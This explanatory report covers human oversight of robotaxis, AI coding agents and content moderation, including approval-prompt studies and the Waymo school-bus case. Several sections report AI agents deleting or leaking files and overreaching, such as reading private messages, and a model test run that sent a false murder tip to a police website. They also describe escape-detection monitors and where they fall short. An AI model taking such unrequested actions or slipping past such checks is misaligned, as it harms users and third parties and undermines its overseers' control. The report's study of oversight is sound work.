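Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* says that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This must be true, because crash reports cover only crashes. As Electrek also points out, Tesla does not disclose how often its teleoperators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether three crashes is many or few.

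### Comparing crash rates

The crash rate for the whole service seems a simpler test of whether the monitors helped. In February, Fortune (2026) repeated Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. That was nearly four times the rate for human drivers, and a monitor was in the car throughout.

The estimate came before Tesla made its narratives public. Alvarez labels six of the 14 crashes as caused by other road users. Excluding those gives one crash per 100,000 miles, but a fair comparison would also exclude from the human rate the crashes that human drivers did not cause. It would also have to treat small bumps the same way for both, and few people report scraping a curb. The mileage is uncertain too, because Electrek extrapolated it from Tesla's figure for paid miles, and half of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger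 in the car. If "paid miles" excludes the driving between fares, the true distance was longer and the crash rate lower.

NHTSA's data cannot settle the question. In a June 2026 letter to the agency, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that it does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was filing its reports on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the narrative in every report as confidential, which Electrek says no other company running automated cars did.

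Measuring the monitors' contribution to safety would require crash rates per mile with and without a monitor, on similar roads and with similar software. Tesla's public totals don't allow this comparison. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3. In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether these included supervised driving. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles.

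### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's remote staff have a narrower job than Tesla's. According to Waymo's letter to Markey (2026), its assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for problems. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant might check whether a car is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. This usually takes seconds, and then the assistant returns to the pool. The car stays in control throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo also says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone answers.

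Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

| Role | Authority | Threshold | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla safety monitor | Ask for remote help; apparently stop the car | Not given in Tesla's letter or crash narratives | Own view from inside the car; kill switch |
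| Tesla remote operator | Advise the car, change its path, drive it as a last resort | A request for help; other actions must fail before driving | Video, audio and remote commands; up to 10 mph |
| Waymo remote assistant | Answer questions and suggest paths, which the car can reject | A request from the car | Depend on the assistant's certification |

This arrangement avoids much of the problem that Mackworth studied. An assistant who handles a series of short requests does not have to stare at an uneventful scene for hours, and can log out for a break while the system passes the work to someone else. Waymo tests assistants on each type of request before they handle real ones, retrains them every six months and bans personal devices from the operations floor. It also measures their accuracy and how long they take. If an assistant makes a mistake, the company immediately suspends their certification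 until they have had more training.

Waymo has too few remote assistants to watch every car. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though not all of the cars are on the road at once. For each hour an assistant is on duty, the fleet drives about 340 miles.

The drawback is that the software now determines when to request human help. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, the car may not send a request, and no assistant will be watching. An assistant who does get a request also hasn't seen what led up to it. A driver who has been watching the street for the last minute knows that the bus ahead has just pulled over, but an assistant may have been looking at another city ten seconds earlier.

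### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers going in either direction on an undivided road must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking school bus laws, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. NHTSA began looking into the problem in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the cars kept passing school buses illegally.

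The best-documented case took place on January 12, 2026, a month after the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

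1. The Waymo car stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, going in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

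Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them.

The assistant's mandate was about as clear as it could be. The assistant had to answer a single question at a definite moment and, as far as the answer shows, a simple reply was enough. The assistant didn't have to know Texas law or choose a path. The question also came at the start of an interaction that normally lasts seconds, so a long unbroken watch over this car can't explain the error, though the assistant may have been tired from earlier work. The car had correctly stopped, and the wrong answer set it moving again.

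This question was narrow but poorly designed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been a reply to either. It also didn't mention the consequences of a wrong answer. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad as the first, an assistant should answer "No" only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. An assistant who treats the question as purely factual will probably answer "No" even when that chance is much higher.

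The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant got it wrong. Its preliminary account leaves out:

- what the assistant could see, including whether it was live video or still images, and whether the lights and stop arms were in view
- how long the assistant had to answer, and how long the answer took
- how many requests the assistant had handled in that shift, and how often the right answer to this question had been "Yes"
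- what training the assistant had on school buses, and whether "I can't tell" was an available reply

Each gap allows a different explanation. A still image might have captured the bus's lights between flashes. If nearly every earlier bus had had its signals off, the assistant might have come to expect the answer to be "No", as people do when they search for rare targets. The drivers who went past the bus might have made it look safe to pass. Or the assistant might have pressed the wrong key, like the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Better cameras would help with the first problem and a confirmation step would help with the last, but neither would do much about the other two.

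Companies often respond to concerns about bad remote advice by saying that the car can reject it. Waymo gave Markey the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That safeguard works when the car's sensors can contradict the advice. On East Oltorf Street, the software had requested help because it could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had less information to check the answer against. The car could have been programmed to stay stopped until its own software was confident that the bus had finished loading, but then requesting help would have served little purpose.

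Philip Koopman, the engineer who commented on Uber's safety report, wrote *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* before the preliminary account appeared. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He adds that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during bus hours and that the company refused. He suggests it could also have put safety drivers in the cars. One of his readers objected that a car with fewer crashes overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. Waymo does report 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles. That supports keeping the cars on the road in general, but it is hardly a reason to keep them near school buses while the fix isn't working.

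As of early September 2026, the NTSB had issued only a preliminary account of the incident. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The final report's recommendations will not be binding.

### The Senate inquiry

On February 3, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent a letter with 14 questions about remote operators to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, compared these operators to aircraft dispatchers, who work under federal regulation. Waymo replied that dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while its assistants respond to single requests.

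The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the resulting report on March 31, with five main findings. None of the companies would reveal how often their remote staff step in. Only Waymo uses staff overseas, and only Waymo has a large share of staff without a US driver's license. The companies' data links differ widely in speed. Every company assured the office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus case puts that in doubt.

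About half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines must have a local driver's license, and Waymo trains them on US road rules. Staff in the United States handle the most complex events, such as collisions. The report treats the overseas staff as a safety risk and raises the question of whether the assistant in the school bus case had a US license. But that assistant was in Michigan and was answering a question about flashing lights, so a missing license is an unlikely explanation for what happened.

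The report compares the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote operator.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff; 250 for overseas staff |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator; 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

These delay figures matter less for assistants than the report implies. Waymo's whole exchange, including the time an assistant needs to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second on the link makes little difference to a stopped car. Tesla had the most reason of the seven companies to measure the delay carefully, because its staff can drive the cars and delay matters much more to someone who is steering, but it did not answer the question.

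Markey had also asked about shifts and fatigue. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a day at their screens, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Waymo gave examples of nine-hour shifts. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has the longest shifts. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour day and night shifts, with breaks that staff must take away from their desks. These shifts are three times as long as Uber allowed after the Tempe crash, though Uber's operators had to watch the road constantly. A remote operator's fatigue over 12 hours depends on how many requests come in, and Aurora did not give a number.

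Zoox's reply leaves some doubt about whether its remote staff are supposed to watch the cars. It says the remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that team members are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Both statements may be true if one person watches the fleet while others answer requests. But an employee who read only that letter would not know whether to speak up about a car that hadn't asked for help.

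The companies had some fair reasons for withholding the number of interventions. May Mobility argued that companies count them differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo pointed out that many of its requests never receive a human answer, and said the data would help competitors. A regulator could address the differences in counting by setting one definition, and the concern about competitors by collecting the numbers confidentially.

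Two other refusals are harder to defend. Markey asked both companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Tesla skipped the question in its letter of March 26, although by then teleoperators had crashed two of its cars in Austin. Waymo declined to answer it five weeks after the school bus incident. Tesla's letter did give its speed limits, and Waymo described its assistants' role at length, but both companies withheld the internal policies Markey had requested. Those would have shown how many vehicles one operator handles, how to escalate a problem, where an operator's authority ends and what an operator is told to do when unsure.

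Remote assistance had no federal standard when the report came out. Markey noted in his letters that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. The AVSC, which wrote the guidance for test drivers, had published a voluntary best practice on remote assistance in 2023. In 2025, before an assistant in Michigan answered "No", Waymo hired TÜV SÜD to audit its program against that best practice and reported that the program had passed.

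Markey urged NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill to regulate remote operators. In June he and Blumenthal also asked the agency to make companies report traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. NHTSA's data covered only crashes, so they would not include a robotaxi that drove past a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

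## Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions to complete a task, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Before some actions, the agent pauses and shows an approval prompt, which requests permission to continue. The prompt goes to whoever is using the agent, whereas a Waymo car sends its questions to trained staff.

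*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how approval prompts work in coding agents, which write and test software on the user's own computer. The model proposes an action, and the program around it, called a harness, checks the action against a set of rules to decide whether to run it, block it or ask the user. The result goes back to the model, which proposes its next action. One session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

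Some products show a prompt before the agent changes any file in the user's project, while others show one only before it changes files outside the project. The user can usually approve the action once, refuse it, or approve it and turn off prompts for similar actions.

### A monitoring job that comes with the software

Users install an AI agent to get work done, and when approval prompts start to appear, they become its monitors without anyone having appointed them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these users then have two roles at once, because they are pursuing their own goals while also having to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. Gaube and colleagues would not count most such users as overseers, because no organization has named or trained them for the role.

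The user has the authority to block an action, since it can't run until she answers the prompt, but the prompt doesn't specify when she should refuse. She might refuse only commands that could destroy something, or anything she didn't ask for, or anything she doesn't understand. These policies would produce very different numbers of refusals.

Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge a request. Zhong and colleagues note that prompts show the command rather than its effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

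Answering approval prompts should be easier than watching Mackworth's clock in that each prompt appears at a definite moment, so the user doesn't have to keep looking for it. Explaining common errors to students in Skitka's study helped them only with wrong directives that appeared on the screen, so a clear rule about what to refuse might help users of agents more than it would help a safety driver. But every refusal delays the user's own work, which gives the user a reason to approve that a hired monitor may not have.

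### What users do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them closely after seeing many of them.

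A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect monitor would approve those 97. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer harmful commands.

Anthropic's comparison of plans and permission prompts seems to support its reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, so they are willing to refuse an agent in some situations. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it arrives when she is already thinking about what she wants. But rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different approach, whereas refusing a command usually means that something looks wrong. The gap shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch more dangerous actions by reading them.

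Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and most of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure covers only prompts that still appear, so it leaves out the people who have largely stopped monitoring.

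Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

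The true share of careful readers may well be lower, because people tend to overstate their own diligence and the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. The survey is more useful for the thresholds that people had invented for themselves. Over three quarters said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. For deletion, 69% said they were less likely to grant permission, and 23% said they would never grant it. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Two colleagues using the same agent on the same project could easily refuse different requests, much as the graders in the German workshops looked for opposite kinds of error.

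Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both. User review was a factor in far fewer reports than the model's own mistakes, which contributed to 168, or weak protections in the harness, which contributed to 218.

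Public reports are a skewed sample, because people seldom write about a prompt that worked. Even so, the 80 cases suggest that fatigue and poor prompts are connected problems. According to Zhong and colleagues, users switch the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Mistakes can also cause permanent loss, which happened in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files.

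### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out how well people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

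The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people too.

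Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This looks like a vigilance decrement, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, the group would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals. Most of the failure was already present near the start, although some testers may have brought a habit of quick approval from earlier work.

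The lack of a stated duty could explain much of the rest. Anthropic doesn't report telling the testers to look out for dangerous commands, and because the study was blind, they weren't told it was about refusing. They were there to complete a coding task. A tester who noticed the command might have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, or that the researchers wanted the task finished. Someone protecting her own files might have refused. The study had no group with clear instructions, so its results can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of an unclear mandate.

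The decline during sessions is also uncertain. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized where in the session the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the beginning. Even with random placement, the decline could have causes other than fatigue. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too and read it with less suspicion.

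Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity, or how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they also refused about 14% of harmless commands, they couldn't tell the two apart. If they refused only one harmless command in a thousand, they could tell them apart fairly well but needed very strong evidence before refusing a command. A stated threshold for refusal would mainly help in the second case.

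The testers also had a much weaker mandate than the classifier. According to Anthropic's engineering article, the classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders, along with exceptions and a definition of the user's consent. So the experiment compared software that had a detailed written threshold with people who apparently had none. A fairer test would give some testers a one-page version of the same rules and place the dangerous command at random. The classifier might still do much better, since it doesn't get bored, but the size of the gap would be more informative.

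Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it reported in the same article that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. This interest makes the study's missing details more important, though it doesn't justify dismissing a gap of 75 percentage points.

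Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness, because users chose their own approval mode. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

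### Letting users write their own rules

One way to give users a threshold is to have them set it before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

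One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model screened the actions first and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The remaining group set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

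| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching prompts approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model first, then user | 44 | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model's help, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

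Most of their rules only postponed the decision until the prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When prompted, people approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at the prompt.

Before the task, participants answered a questionnaire about how an agent should handle various actions. People in the rule-writing group later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Stating a clear preference beforehand did not ensure that they would apply it when prompted.

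Fatigue is an unlikely explanation. People asked to approve each action spent an average of 142 seconds on their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. The rule-writers spent 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. They may have relaxed because they had set up a safeguard, or assumed that a request covered by their own rule was probably acceptable. Yan's experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions that their rules sent back to them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

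Random assignment broke down partway through, when Yan recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group. Among the people recruited before that, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The definition of overreach is a more serious problem. Yan counted any action that the day's goals did not require, but a participant may have been glad of $12 travel insurance. In the group that had to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. That call is arguably good service, so approving it is not much of a failure of oversight.

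Reading private messages is harder to defend, yet 74% of the rule-writers who saw that prompt approved it, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones. Ten of the 35 rule-writers chose it, while 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they couldn't know what requests would come. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would do before they choose. An employer could include similar examples in a mandate, since a monitor who has seen three requests she should refuse probably has a better idea of when to refuse than one who has only read "use your judgment".

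### Fewer prompts or better ones

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code removes most of the prompts. Low-risk actions such as reading files run without review, and so do edits within the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, where a quick filter flags anything that might be dangerous and a slower stage reconsiders the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

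Anthropic chose a threshold that interrupts people less but lets more overeager actions through. In its earlier tests, the quick first-stage filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, an imprecise figure because it comes from only 52 cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

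In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that it can delete anything permanently. The user can judge this better than any classifier, because she knows what she meant. The experiment with 1,053 testers hardly measured that advantage, since the dangerous command had nothing to do with anything they wanted.

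That suggests using the person for questions of intention and the classifier for recognizing danger. Anthropic instead divides the work by stakes, advising users to still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is sensible, but the user has to recognize which changes are high-stakes. She may also have had little recent practice at reviewing commands, which is much the same problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. But she would face far fewer prompts, and each would be more likely to matter.

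Yan's results give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. In the group where a model chose which actions to escalate, seven of every ten prompts were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 in the group asked to approve every action. Yet both groups blocked about the same share of overreaching actions. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer, so prompts that gave the model's reason for escalating might work better.

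Mitchell and colleagues think the main problem is the design of the overseer's job. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention, skill and judgment it requires. They recommend deliberate friction at important moments, such as having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or asking her what assumption her approval rests on. They would also group related actions so people can judge them together, and design interfaces that direct attention to what matters.

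Their other proposals, for employers, include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. This would address a conflict of interest in ordinary approval prompts, where the person who checks the action is also waiting for the result.

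Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections in the paper. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The researchers agree these would help, but say no interface can fix the fatigue of a long session. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

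Approval prompts could also create a feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor confident summaries that are easy to approve over ones that help people notice problems. This is a hypothesis, but a company could test it by comparing approvals with independent reviews of the same work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't test its proposals together. Older research on vigilance gives good support for breaks and planted errors. Friction is riskier, because many users of coding agents have already responded to it by switching the prompts off. A company can prevent its employees from doing that and can rotate them to other tasks, but a person using an agent at home has no manager to do either. Friction probably has to be rare for users to keep it on, so something else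 must handle the routine approvals, and the two approaches may have to be used together. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks for properties that need no human judgment.

Planted errors seem the easiest of these ideas to try, since Anthropic has already built most of what they need. Its experiment showed people a dangerous command that could do no harm and recorded their answers. If users were also told immediately afterward that the command was a test and what it would have done, the procedure would be much like the airports' tests with fake weapons. A company could then check whether users who approved one such command were more careful with the next.

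Zhong and colleagues propose moving much of the review to the end of the task. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files in a temporary state until the user accepts or rejects them. It asks the user for approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. Of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user less often than the usual arrangement, and the agents succeeded just as often.

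This gives the user better information, because she sees which files changed instead of a command that might change them. It also gives her time, since a mistake at the prompt no longer destroys anything. But she still has to notice one bad deletion in what may be a long list of reasonable changes, and she will see that list when the work looks finished and she wants to move on.

### A run with nobody at the prompt

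An approval prompt is useless if nobody is there to answer it, and companies often run agents unattended, including when they test their own models. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about the case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

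The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the same date. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic disclosed the incident that week in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites.

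Fortune's account doesn't identify anyone assigned to watch the run or explain why 81 days passed before the police heard about it. It also doesn't give the date Anthropic found the tip, so Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating the tip after finding it. But someone watching live who had the power to stop the run could have prevented the submission, and someone who read the record the next day could have warned the police within the week.

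Anthropic had other kinds of monitoring by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over records of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models to look for similar escapes.

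Neither check was well suited to finding the Philadelphia tip. The classifier could not have helped unless it was already running in July. Even then, the model's task was to use webpages, so its access to them would not have been unexpected. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so a search through evaluations of unreleased models would not have covered it. Filling in a form is also ordinary on a website, and nobody complained about this one because a spam filter had caught it.

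This explanation is an inference from the dates and the stated purpose of each check. If it is right, the delay had little to do with lapses in attention. Anthropic's monitors were looking for models that left the test environment, and this model had apparently been sent onto the web as part of the test. A person could have responded to every alert from the classifier and still never have heard about the tip. To find the tip sooner, Anthropic would have needed to make someone responsible for checking what its models had submitted to real websites, whether or not an alarm had gone off.

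## Human review of AI moderation and flagged chatbot conversations

Social networks and chatbot companies pay people to review what their software flags. Content moderators check posts flagged as possible violations of the platform's rules, often hundreds in a shift, and decide whether each one stays up. Reviewers at chatbot companies read private conversations that a classifier has flagged as possibly dangerous. A moderator's mistake usually means that someone loses a post, while a chatbot reviewer may have to judge whether a stranger typing about guns is planning a murder or writing a story.

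### Checking an automated moderator

On a large platform, a policy team writes the rules and turns them into detailed guidelines for moderators. Classifiers estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform removes the clearest cases automatically and sends less certain ones to a queue for human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, orders its queue by how serious the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A moderator can leave a post up, remove it or escalate it to a specialist team.

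Casey Newton described the pace of this work in The Verge in 2019, after interviewing moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix. One of them spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. Auditors rechecked a sample of his decisions, and his target was 95% accuracy. They counted it as an error if he removed the right post but gave the wrong reason. He had more explicit rules than Uber's safety drivers, and his employer checked his work far more often.

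Even rules this detailed are useless if they don't reach the moderator. In 2017 Facebook wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, though the platform barred support for him. The company did not transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system the next year. The guidance was missing for three years, until the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, took up a case about one such post in 2021. During that time, a moderator who read every word and followed the available guidelines exactly could still have removed posts that Facebook meant to allow.

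Another Board decision, from 2022, concerned a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added it to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed matching posts automatically. Of the users who lost a post this way, 215 appealed, and 98% of the appeals succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The people who handled the appeals were evidently paying attention, since they nearly always reached the right answer, but apparently none of them had the job of finding out why the same cartoon kept appearing in appeals.

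The Board has also questioned how much moderators know about the decision they are checking. In 2021 it reviewed the removal of an Indigenous artist's post, which Facebook's software had flagged and two moderators had in turn judged to be hate speech. The Board asked the company to test whether people handle appeals more accurately when they know that a user has contested the first decision. This would be a small change to the mandate, but moderators would know to look for a mistake instead of simply rating the post again.

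In January 2025, after estimating that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, Meta raised the confidence level its software had to reach before removing a post. For less serious violations, it began waiting for a user to complain before acting. By the company's count, mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

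### Moderators and AI recommendations

One way to divide the work between moderators and software is to have people write rules for when to trust a model. Vivian Lai and colleagues tried this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) with a model that detects toxic comments. A rule might let the model decide about any comment that contains a particular insult. The researchers tested this approach on comments like those in the model's training data and on comments from a different source, and found that the rules could improve on the model's own performance.

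With conditional delegation, a person makes a few decisions about the model instead of thousands about posts, so they have much less to watch. Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote only sent the decision back to them later, but under conditional delegation the model decides the cases a rule covers and the person doesn't see them again. The person therefore has to know where the model is reliable and notice when that changes.

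Language models have since taken on more of the sorting. Kurt Thomas and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that a language model's verdicts matched those of human raters on about 90% of 50,000 comments. They proposed using such models to filter out harmless posts, point out possible errors in human ratings and give reviewers context. When they piloted these ideas in a real review queue, precision (the share of flagged items that really broke the rules) and recall (the share of violations caught) each rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. These gains may have come from an easier queue rather than more careful reviewers.

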